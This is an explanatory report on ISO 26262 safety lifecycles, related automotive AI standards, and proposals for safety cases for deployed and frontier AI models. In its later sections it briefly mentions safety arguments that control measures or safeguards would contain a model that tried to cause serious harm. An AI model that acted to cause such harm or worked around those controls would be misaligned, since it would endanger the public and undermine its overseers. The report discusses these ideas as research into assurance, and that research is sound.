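# ISO 26262 safety cases and lifecycle records as a template for assuring deployed AI models

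## What ISO 26262 requires carmakers to record

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A carmaker that follows the standard works through a set sequence of safety activities, from the first description of a vehicle function to the scrapping of the vehicle, and records the result of each. These results are called work products, and they are the documents and other outputs that the standard's clauses require. With a complete set of work products, an engineer can trace a software requirement to the hazard it addresses, the version of the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

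Like carmakers, developers of AI models release products that can do harm and keep changing them after release. Whether they could keep the same kind of record is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what carmakers write down.

### Editions and structure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the first edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, in November 2011. It covered series production passenger cars with a gross mass of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in December 2018, also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, but not mopeds. Both editions adapt IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in industry.

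The 2018 edition has twelve parts. Part 2 covers management, Part 3 the concept phase, Parts 4 to 6 system, hardware and software development, and Part 7 production and everything after it. Part 8 covers the supporting processes that run alongside all of these. The remaining parts cover vocabulary, methods of analysis, guidance and adaptation for motorcycles.

ISO is preparing a third edition. It marked the 2018 text for revision in July 2024 and opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026. That ballot runs into January 2027, so carmakers still work to the 2018 edition and its clause numbers. Some headings may change. In *Road vehicles*, the German standards body DIN lists the new Part 3 as "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase".

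A company that claims compliance must meet every requirement, with two exceptions that both create records. It can tailor the safety activities and show that a requirement does not apply, or it can write a rationale for not meeting the requirement and have that rationale evaluated.

### From item definition to safety goal

The lifecycle is easiest to follow through one function, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, adopted a requirement for AEB on light vehicles in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule describes AEB as relying on sensors and subsystems that work together to detect an imminent crash. The system brakes if the driver has not. It can fail by staying idle when a crash is coming, or by braking hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind. From here on, this report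 uses braking without cause as its example, with invented figures and identifiers.

The carmaker starts by writing an item definition (Part 3, clause 5). The item is the vehicle-level system or function to which the carmaker applies the standard. The definition must describe the item's functionality, boundary, interfaces, environmental conditions, legal requirements and known hazards. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), it would list the camera, the radar, the control unit that combines their signals, and the request that this unit sends to the brakes. If the brake hydraulics belong to a different item, the engineers record that and their assumptions about how the hydraulics respond.

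Next comes the hazard analysis and risk assessment (clause 6). Engineers pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone, and rate every pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often a vehicle is in the situation. E4 covers situations that fill more than a tenth of average driving time.
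- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than nine in ten could.

These ratings fix the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO defines it as one of four levels that specify which requirements and safety measures are necessary, with D the most stringent and A the least. The standard has a lookup table for this step, but for ratings of 1 and above a simple sum reproduces it:

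| Severity + exposure + controllability | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management. It is not an ASIL, and it means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

For braking without cause at motorway speed, a team might choose S3 because the lorry may crush the rear of the car, E3 because close following traffic is common but not constant, and C3 because the lorry driver has almost no time to react. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. A team that thought close following took up more than a tenth of driving time would choose E4, which gives ASIL D. The grade therefore depends on judgements about traffic and people, which the carmaker has to validate later. The ASIL sets how rigorously the developers must work based on the harm a fault could cause, regardless of how likely the software is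 to contain one.

The team then writes a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement for the item that inherits the ASIL of the hazardous event. In this case, the goal might be that the car shall not brake automatically at more than 2 m/s² for longer than 200 milliseconds unless a collision is imminent (ASIL C). In the functional safety concept (clause 7), the engineers derive more specific requirements from the goal and allocate each one to an element of the item. For example, the control unit may request hard braking only when the camera and radar both detect an obstacle. The concept usually includes a safe state, which ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, defines as a state that a system enters to avoid unreasonable risk. In AEB's safe state, the function is off and a warning lamp is on.

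At this point, engineers may place redundant requirements on two sufficiently independent elements and lower the ASIL on each. An ASIL C requirement could become ASIL B for the radar path and ASIL A for the camera path. Engineers write these as B(C) and A(C) to keep the original grade visible.

### Requirements, design and the V-model

Engineers then specify the requirements in more detail. The technical safety concept (Part 4, clause 6) turns the agreement between camera and radar into system behaviour. Each braking request carries a counter and a checksum, and the brake controller discards a request that fails either check. Software requirements (Part 6) are specific enough for a programmer to implement, for example that a given function sets the braking request to zero if one sensor has not confirmed the obstacle for three processing cycles. Part 5 covers the equivalent work for circuits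 and chips. Every requirement at these levels inherits the ASIL of its safety goal, unless the engineers have split it.

ISO organises this work around the V-model, a V-shaped diagram of development. Specification and design run down the left arm, from the whole system to single software units, and integration and testing run back up the right. Each test on the right checks the work against the specification at the same level on the left. A unit test checks the three-cycle rule, an integration test checks that the brake controller discards a corrupted request, and a test in the vehicle checks the safety goal. The system, hardware and software each have their own V.

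The ASIL determines how thorough all this must be. Many clauses contain tables that rate methods at each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. A team may substitute another method if it gives a rationale. The software tables include branch coverage, the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that a test executes. This measure is highly recommended for the AEB software at ASIL C, and it presupposes that people wrote the program's logic as branches.

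Verification means checking that a result meets its specified requirements. For example, an engineer might feed a false radar echo into the control unit on a test bench and confirm that no braking request comes out. Safety validation (Part 4, clause 8) takes place at the top of the right arm and concerns the safety goals and the assumptions behind them. The team had assumed that a following driver can cope with a braking pulse of 2 m/s² lasting 200 milliseconds. Validation would test that assumption, perhaps with ordinary drivers on a closed track. A system can pass every verification step and still fail validation if the engineers built exactly what they specified but the specification was based on a wrong assumption about what drivers can cope with.

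### Release and the years after

Before production, reviewers with some independence from the project examine the work products, audit the processes and assess whether the item achieves functional safety. These checks are the standard's "confirmation measures" (Part 2, clause 6.4.9). The release for production (clause 6.4.13) follows and also produces a report, in which a named person signs off a named version of the AEB system based on the safety case and the assessment.

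Part 7 covers production, operation, service and decommissioning, and the carmaker has to start planning for them during system development. The carmaker writes repair instructions so that, for example, a workshop that replaces a windscreen also realigns the camera behind it. It also sets up field monitoring, which is the collection and assessment of safety information about a product in use. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), this information comes from driver complaints, workshop reports and stored fault codes. If several owners report that the car braked for no reason, the carmaker logs a safety anomaly, and Part 2 (clause 5.4.3) requires a process to ensure that each anomaly is adequately resolved.

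### The supporting processes of Part 8

These documents are of little use unless readers can tell which versions belong together. Part 8 sets out the rules for linking them. Some of its clauses cover matters such as software tools and reused components, while clauses 6 to 10 cover five processes that matter for any record of a changing product.

| Process | Clause | What the carmaker does | Record in the AEB example |
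|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | 6 | Gives each safety requirement an identifier, a status and an ASIL, and links it to its source, its implementation and its test | Requirement 114 (both sensors must agree), with links up to the safety goal and down to the code and test case 392 |
| Configuration management | 7 | Identifies everything whose versions must be under control, so that an earlier state can be recreated | A list of the exact control software, radar firmware, parameter file and documents in release 4.2 |
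| Change management | 8 | Analyses, decides on and documents each proposed change | A change request, an impact analysis, a decision and a change report |
| Verification | 9 | Plans, specifies, executes and evaluates checks | A plan, a test specification, and a report with results for a stated version |
| Documentation management | 10 | Keeps documents identifiable, current and available | Title, author, approver, revision and status on every document |

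Requirements management produces traceability, the recorded links from a hazard to a requirement, to its implementation and to the test that checks it. The links can be followed in both directions. An assessor can start with a hazard, such as braking without cause, and find the relevant test case and confirm that it passed. A programmer who finds a strange line of code can trace it back to the requirement and hazard behind it to learn why it is needed.

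Configuration management covers configuration items, whose versions the carmaker must identify and control, and baselines. ISO defines a baseline as a version of an approved set of work products, items or elements that serves as a basis for change. Source code is only part of such a set. The standard's vocabulary separately defines calibration data, the parameter values that engineers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed. Calibration data contain no executable code, but they can change how a car behaves. For example, if the threshold at which automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates is stored in a parameter file, someone can make the car brake more readily without changing the program.

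Suppose an engineer wants to change the threshold so that the car reacts earlier to cyclists. Under clause 8, the engineer files a change request that gives the reason, the exact change and the baseline it starts from. Specialists then carry out an impact analysis to determine what the change would affect and which evidence must be redone. They follow the trace links from the threshold and find that it affects requirement 114, eleven test cases and the validation study with following drivers. The people responsible accept, reject or postpone the request. If they accept it, the team changes the file, repeats the affected tests, updates the documents and sets a new baseline. The analysis takes most of the labour, and its quality depends on whether the trace links were complete.

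Carmakers seldom build a whole automatic emergency braking (AEB) system themselves. One supplier may deliver the radar and another the brake controller. Part 8 (clause 5) therefore requires the customer and supplier to agree in writing on who carries out each safety activity and which work products they exchange. If the radar supplier ships new firmware, the carmaker needs enough of the supplier's evidence to judge how the firmware affects the whole system.

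### The safety case

The safety case (Part 2, clause 6.4.8) brings all of this evidence together. ELISA gives a common definition: in short, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. A safety case contains a claim that can be true or false, work products that serve as evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence gives reason to believe the claim. A folder of test reports is not a safety case, because it leaves readers to work out what the reports show together.

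Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that grew out of research at the University of York in the 1990s. Each kind of statement has its own shape. Arrows run from every goal to whatever supports it, until each branch ends in a piece of evidence. A small case for AEB might contain these elements:

| GSN element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal (claim) | Rectangle | AEB release 4.2 is acceptably safe with regard to braking without cause on public roads |
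| Context | Rounded rectangle | Item definition, revision 7; hazard analysis, revision 5 |
| Strategy (argument) | Parallelogram | Argue over each malfunction in the hazard analysis that could cause such braking |
| Sub-goal 1 | Rectangle | A fault in one sensor cannot trigger hard braking |
| Solution 1 (evidence) | Circle | Fault injection report for release 4.2 |
| Sub-goal 2 | Rectangle | A corrupted request cannot reach the brakes |
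| Solution 2 (evidence) | Circle | Integration test report for release 4.2 |
| Assumption | Oval | Following drivers can cope with a braking pulse of up to 200 milliseconds |

Drawing the argument this way lets a critic challenge specific steps. A critic can accept both test reports but object that the list of malfunctions is incomplete. If it is, the strategy fails and the reports no longer establish the top goal. The critic can also dispute the assumption about drivers, or ask why the fault injection report, which belongs to release 4.1, should hold for 4.2. The notation makes a weak step harder to hide than it would be in two hundred pages of prose, though it cannot make a weak argument strong.

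### Hazards without a fault

Like the strategy in that small case, ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. It addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and its scope expressly excludes the systems' nominal performance, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. The first edition gave brake systems and adaptive cruise control as examples of systems to which this exclusion applied.

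The gap is large for AEB. A car with a faultless camera and radar, running software that fully matches its specification, can still brake hard as it approaches a steel sign gantry at the top of a rise. This can happen if the radar returns a strong echo and the camera image looks like the back of a stationary lorry. No component has failed, but the sensors and the algorithm were not good enough for that scene.

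ISO added a second standard for such cases, first as a preliminary specification in 2019 and then as ISO 21448 in 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that fall short of what the situation demands when no fault is present, including when people misuse them in foreseeable ways. Engineers who apply it look for triggering conditions, such as the gantry on the rise. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. The unknown group is harder because engineers cannot write requirements for scenarios nobody has thought of. A third document, ISO/PAS 8800 of 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles.

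### What a deployed AI model consists of

A present-day AI model is built around a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The numbers in those operations are the weights, and a large language model has billions or more. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on example data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, so no engineer chooses them individually. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Its developer then trains it on smaller sets of examples and on scored answers to make it follow instructions and decline certain requests. At some point the developer saves the weights and releases that copy.

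Besides its weights, a deployed model usually has software that splits text into units the network can process, settings that control how random its answers are, and standing instructions that the user may not see. It often also has filters that block some inputs or outputs, tools such as web search, and documents that the system looks up while answering. Many developers also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should behave. This is the closest thing to a requirements document, but developers train the model towards it rather than compiling it into the weights as a programmer compiles source code.

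Each of these parts can change after release. Retraining produces new weights by running training again, usually with changed data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and customers can often do it too, especially when the developer has made the weights available for download. A deployment update is any change to a model in service or to the software and instructions around it, with or without new weights. Examples include adding a sentence to the standing instructions, making a filter stricter, and switching to lower-precision arithmetic to make the model cheaper to run. Some changes happen without a decision by the developer. If a model answers from web pages, its answers can shift when somebody else edits a page.

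## The case for extending the ISO 26262 lifecycle to AI models

Carmakers already know how to change a product and record the change, so some safety engineers want to extend ISO 26262 to machine learning rather than write a separate standard. Most of these engineers work on cars, and they have in mind a single AI component, such as a neural network that finds lane markings in a camera image. They discuss general-purpose models only at the end of their argument, if at all.

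Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, give several reasons for extending ISO 26262 instead of writing a separate standard. A separate standard would take a great deal of drafting, review and negotiation, and it could contradict the standards that carmakers already follow. Carmakers have used ISO 26262 since 2011, so they and their suppliers share its vocabulary. A neural network in a car also exchanges data with conventional software and runs on safety-related hardware, so engineers have to integrate and test it under ISO 26262 anyway. Finally, the standard often names a method, such as fault injection testing, without defining it in detail, so engineers can work out an equivalent for neural networks without waiting for an amendment.

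ISO 26262 also forces a team to record its decisions before release. A company has to produce every work product or justify leaving it out. If a work product must state which weather the training images cover, a team that collected images only in summer has to write that down, and an assessor can object. Radlak and colleagues contrast this with academic practice, where researchers often rank object detectors by a single accuracy score on a shared dataset and pay little attention to labeling mistakes.

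### How much of Part 6 applies to a neural network

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, were the first to try to work out which parts of the standard machine learning affects. They reviewed the ten parts of the 2011 edition and found that only the hazard analysis in Part 3 and software development in Part 6 needed different treatment for machine learning.

Part 6 lists 75 software development techniques, of which 34 apply to single software units and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. Salay and colleagues checked each of the 34 against a trained model. Some work unchanged, mostly because they treat the software as a black box. For example, an engineer can test a neural network at the boundaries of its input range just as well as a hand-written program. Engineers can also use fault injection, by breaking links in the network or changing weights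 at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, colleagues read through code together, and nobody can read a list of weights that way. About 40% of the 34 do not apply at all, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, because the model has no variable names.

They propose requiring teams to meet the intent of a technique rather than follow its details. The rule about variable names exists to make code clear enough for people to spot mistakes, so the standard could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and allow different ones for each technology. This goes a little further than the existing rule that a team may substitute another method if it gives a rationale. The drawback is that someone must then judge whether a proposed substitute serves the purpose.

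The count is less reassuring for the most dangerous functions, because many of the techniques that apply directly are highly recommended mostly at the lower ASILs. In a follow-up analysis, Salay and Czarnecki found that about 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques were usable or adaptable. Radlak and colleagues object that this figure does not show how well the techniques catch faults peculiar to machine learning.

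Salay and colleagues found that existing kinds of failure analysis apply to trained models. A trained model can have faults that ordinary software cannot, such as faults in its training set or learning algorithm, but each one shows up as a wrong output for some input, which is how most software fails. Where a training set replaces a complete specification, they would relax the requirement for completeness and require partial specifications and measures of data coverage.

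The one firm limit Salay and colleagues set is that carmakers should use machine learning only inside components, with conventional code connecting them. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Any division of labour inside the network emerges from training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. ISO 26262 assumes a stable hierarchy of parts, so they recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs.

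### The lane-keeping example

Radlak and colleagues also leave out end-to-end systems, but they think the 2017 analysis started too late in the V-model. If machine-learning engineers join only when software development begins, the hardware may already be fixed. A team that then wants two independent networks may have a processor for only one. Radlak and colleagues therefore begin with the item definition and assign machine-learning work to existing work products in Parts 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8.

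Their example is a system that keeps a car in its lane on a dry motorway, in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system misreads the lane because the model was not trained on that pattern of markings, and the safety goal is to prevent the car from leaving its lane. The functional safety requirements already include updates. The car must recognise unfamiliar scenes and send them to a server, the developer must update the model with labelled versions of those scenes, and the car must receive the new model. The computers that perform these updates are part of the item.

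The software safety requirements (Part 6, clause 6) cover the dataset as well as the model. Images must come from different types of road and weather. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, pixel by pixel, and a third repeats the work on a random 10% of the images. Radlak and colleagues chose that percentage arbitrarily and say a real project should derive it statistically. They expect the requirements to be among the hardest work products to write, because engineers still know too little about how neural networks work.

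The team then trains the model and freezes its weights. These weights are the work product for this step, and verification applies only to them. If they changed after testing, the test report would no longer describe the current model.

The example also includes invented findings that show what the documents are for. An analysis of dependent failures shows that someone made the "independent" second set of labels by shifting the first set by a constant distance. Final software testing shows that the dataset contains no motorways in winter and that the runtime monitor, which should detect unfamiliar conditions, still lets the driver switch the system on in winter. A good score on the test images could have hidden both problems.

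After release, the carmaker monitors vehicles for signs that the model has become outdated, such as inputs unlike anything in the training data. The monitoring plan states who processes which data and how often. The change management plan (Part 8, clause 8) is written for continuous delivery rather than a single delivery at the start of production. It lists the events that could lead to a change, including planned updates, anomalies in the field and new legal requirements. If a new law requires extra test cases, for instance, the team may have to retrain the model.

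All of this shows that the existing forms can hold the information, but not that filling them in makes a car safer. Radlak and colleagues did not develop a system this way because that would have required collecting a dataset based on written requirements and running road tests. They call their mapping a preliminary proposal until a dedicated standard exists.

### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can produce faster than a full standard. It largely follows the route that Radlak and colleagues recommended. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 to cover cases where the system works as built but performs too poorly. An annex reviews ISO 26262 for gaps in its coverage of machine learning, much as Salay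 and colleagues had done.

The document covers only AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and deals mainly with machine learning. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so an AI team receives its safety requirements from the vehicle team and does not rate severity, exposure or controllability itself.

Clauses 1 to 6 cover scope, terms, conformity and basic concepts. Clauses 7 to 15 contain the requirements, and *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) counts 49 of them. Each of these clauses ends with a list of work products.

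| Clause | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI safety management | The AI safety lifecycle and repeated rounds of development |
| 8 | Assurance arguments | How to structure the argument, which evidence to use and how to evaluate it |
| 9 | AI safety requirements | How to turn requirements from the vehicle into limits on the AI system's errors |
| 10 | Technology and architecture | How to choose a type of AI and add protective measures around it |
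| 11 | Data | The dataset lifecycle |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Tests of the AI component and system, in simulation and physically |
| 13 | Safety analysis | How to find the causes of AI errors, including from test results |
| 14 | Operation | Field data, renewed evaluation of the argument, and retraining |
| 15 | Tools | Whether the team can trust its training frameworks and other software tools |

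The AI safety lifecycle links these clauses in a loop. Suppose the AEB camera uses a neural network, and the vehicle team requires it not to report vehicles that are not there. The AI team would turn this into a maximum rate of false detections for a stated range of light, weather and distance (clause 9). It would specify how many images of sign gantries the dataset needs (clause 11) and test the trained network against the limit (clause 12). If the network fails, the team looks for the cause through safety analysis (clause 13). It can then improve the data or the design, or ask the vehicle team for a measure outside the AI system, such as requiring the radar to confirm each detection. Once the network meets its requirements, the team evaluates the whole assurance argument before integrating the network into the car. If the argument later turns out to be invalid, the team returns to an earlier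 step.

The dataset has its own lifecycle, in which the team writes its requirements, designs it, collects and labels the data, verifies and validates the result, and maintains it. The team also does a dataset safety analysis to find gaps that could affect safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, stress that every AI safety requirement needs a link to its dataset requirements that engineers can follow in both directions. This extends the traceability in ISO 26262 to data.

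The assurance argument in clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 serves as a safety case for the AI system. The clause covers both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and an annex contains an example argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that work on the argument spans the entire lifecycle. ISO gives the argument great weight because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that ISO considered it impossible to specify in detail a process or product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project has to make that case for itself. A company can therefore meet the requirements only by arguing well, and two assessors may disagree about whether it has.

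The document clearly covers models that change between releases, since clause 14.8.3 deals with "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft also had a section on modifying AI models. It is less clear whether the document covers models that learn in service, adjusting their own weights while the car is on the road. The published version has no heading on this. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the developer must have any modified AI system approved again before it returns to operation. On that reading, a car could collect data as it drives, but a model that learned in service would need a new approval after every adjustment. In the lane-keeping example, learning likewise happens on a server, and only finished models go to the car.

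### Use in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have since applied ISO/PAS 8800 to several components, mostly as demonstrations. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, takes an object detector through the lifecycle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does the same for a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model, while ISO 26262 still covers the system's conventional parts. ISO 21448 does not apply because the function has no complex sensors.

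In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) use a neural network in place of a physical sensor to estimate the position of an electric motor's rotor. They tested it on a motor running at 6,000 revolutions per minute, which they acknowledge is below full automotive scale. Since they found little guidance on using the three documents together, they placed the clauses of all three on a single V-model. They warn that without such a plan, teams may duplicate documents or contradict themselves. Their lifecycle also requires engineers to reassess the safety assumptions whenever they update a model.

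Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm chose a function that ISO 26262 hardly covers. Their car offers hands-off driving on motorways, and an AI module checks whether it is on one. If the module mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the driver may let go of the wheel in the wrong place. The hazard analysis gives S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the hazard is rated QM. But when they analyse the function under ISO 21448, they find a hazard that needs further assessment. They then derive nine requirements for the module. For example, it must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, and the car must start handing control back within 100 milliseconds if the module's confidence falls below 0.80. They offer the list as a proof of concept, but it shows that engineers can turn a broad safety concern into testable requirements.

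*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 starts by assuming somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The AI team could therefore meet its targets without anyone knowing whether those targets keep the vehicle's risk acceptable.

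Everyday use of ISO/PAS 8800 lags behind the demonstrations. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve people for their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written in partnership with IBM. Some of the practitioners knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal arrangements for following it were "largely absent" from their organisations. It is still new and no law requires companies to follow it, but regulators have begun to refer to it. GlobalAutoRegs lists a United Nations document that matches 23 risks of automotive AI to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks.

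ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision in February 2026 and dropped a plan to split it into two further specifications. On 7 October 2026 it registered two full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements that do not depend on a particular AI technology or application. Later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning.

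### From a vehicle component to a general-purpose model

A lane detector has one job, a known set of sensors and a stated range of roads, while a general-purpose language model may draft a contract in one conversation and answer a medical question in the next. None of the car engineers discussed so far proposes ISO 26262 for such a model on its own. The automotive designs most like a language model, in which one large network does everything, are the ones Salay and colleagues wanted to keep out of the standard. Supporters of extending the lifecycle to general-purpose models therefore have to argue from what the car standards already allow.

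Supporters of the extension can cite the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle but allows people to use the document as a reference where a field has no safety guidance of its own. The planned Part 2 also helps their case because its requirements will fit any AI technology, although it too will apply only to road vehicles. Much of what Radlak and colleagues want recorded has little to do with road vehicles in particular. A language model developer could write down what its training data must contain, freeze the weights before testing them, and list in advance the events that will lead to an update.

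The harder problem is the missing item definition, and here supporters can borrow from how carmakers work with suppliers. A chip manufacturer often does not know which car its chip will end up in. ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", so it assumes certain safety requirements, builds to them and states the assumptions. The carmaker then checks whether those assumptions hold in its vehicle. Similarly, a model developer could publish its evidence and assumptions with each version. A company that used the model to summarise patient notes in hospitals would write the item definition and hazard analysis for that product, so nobody would have to show that the model is safe for every purpose.

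*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tests part of this idea on large language models in cars. It distinguishes upstream assurance, which concerns the model provider's work, from downstream assurance, which concerns the system around the model. The paper builds a GSN safety argument for one vehicle architecture and one hazardous event, delayed steering, with two controls. Even in this narrow case, it finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of getting a model to act in line with human values, and carmakers have little influence over much of that problem because it lies upstream.

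The supplier analogy depends on what model providers are willing to share. A carmaker can require a radar supplier, by contract, to deliver specific work products. A hospital software company that pays for access to a language model would need comparable evidence from the model's developer, but it is usually one of thousands of customers, and the developer may regard its training data as a trade secret.

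## The case against copying the lifecycle

A law or a contract could remove the practical obstacle of trade secrets, but other objections to the ISO 26262 template would remain even if model developers shared all their evidence. Some critics would keep the safety case but drop the prescribed steps, so that each developer could choose the argument and evidence that suit its model. Others doubt that a lifecycle or a safety case would show much about whether a general-purpose model is safe.

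### Safety cases without prescribed steps

A regulator can tell a company what to do, or it can set a goal and ask the company to show that the goal has been met. In the goal-based approach, which Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, the company makes claims about a system and supports them with arguments and evidence. ISO 26262 mixes the two approaches, because it requires a safety case but gives the company limited freedom over what goes into it.

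UL 4600 leaves much more to the company than ISO 26262 does. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, published the standard in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The company must write a safety case and have independent assessors examine it, but it may use any design process, and there is no minimum test mileage. Instead of prescribing steps, the standard has long lists of topics that the case must cover or justify leaving out. The company can reuse its ISO 26262 work products as evidence. It must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case stopped being true. If the case claims that a driverless car misjudges a cyclist's path no more than once in a million kilometres, the company must count those errors on the road.

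Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose a similar approach for the most capable general-purpose systems, in which the developer would start by assuming its system is unsafe and would have to show otherwise. They argue that experts do not yet know which specific actions reliably make these systems safe, so a regulator that wrote detailed rules might lock in poor ones. The developers have most of the relevant information and expertise. They are also few and wealthy, so they can afford a tailored argument.

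Their illustrative safety case has four components:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with 1 trillion parameters, available to anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries |
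| Evidence | Expert opinion on which capabilities would be dangerous, capability tests, reports from outside testers, and a forecast of later improvements |

The scope also limits how long the safety case holds. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, plus some further training, and must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance.

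The weak step is from the evidence to the objective. No capability test can measure a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sound for a real system. They expect early cases to use broader objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold. They also expect inability arguments, which claim that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm, to stop working as models improve. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards contain the model, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other trusted AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

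The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) review the institute's publications, which are mostly partial examples called sketches or templates. One template is an argument that a model cannot give much help with cyberattacks. A sketch written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is an argument that control measures would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the institute presented safety cases as an approach that could scale to more capable systems, but listed open problems, including which notation to use and what the top-level goal should be.

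Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, try to make such arguments reusable. They work mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In their account, a traditional safety case depends on a precise specification, a stable design and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. They therefore classify the claims, arguments and evidence that a developer can combine, and offer templates for assembling them. They also provide patterns for four recurring situations:

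- The team discovers capabilities and failures through testing.
- No correct answer exists against which to judge the system.
- The model keeps changing after release.
- The team must decide whether a risk falls below a threshold.

Lee and colleagues use a government system that evaluates tenders as their case study. If officials disagree about the right score for a bid, the agency could argue that the AI system is no worse than the human assessors it replaces. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker, because nobody formally certified the existing human system either. If the assessors were biased against small firms, an AI system with the same bias would meet that standard.

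The proposal brings back much of the record-keeping in Part 8 of ISO 26262. One tool would update the safety case after each design change or round of testing and keep the links between risks, controls and results. Another would store approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. A developer that chooses its own argument still has to know which model the evidence describes. An agency that builds its tender system on another company's model may not know this, because the provider can change the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues note.

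Flexibility also has drawbacks for the public. Buhl and colleagues point out that rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to check, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Two reviewers may also reach different decisions on similar cases. They suggest that regulators could set firm rules for well-understood risks and use safety cases for the most advanced systems, then turn good practice into rules as the technology develops.

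### A case that begins at design

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition at the University of York, think people working on frontier AI have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. In most of the proposals they review, the case justifies releasing a model the developer has already built. In safety engineering, the case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped.

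They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds into an engine to see whether it survives, but that test is one step among many. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash would not be enough. By contrast, an influential 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues applies the safety case to a "deployment window" and concentrates on the decision to deploy. Hilton and colleagues discuss earlier stages but suggest separate documents, such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another.

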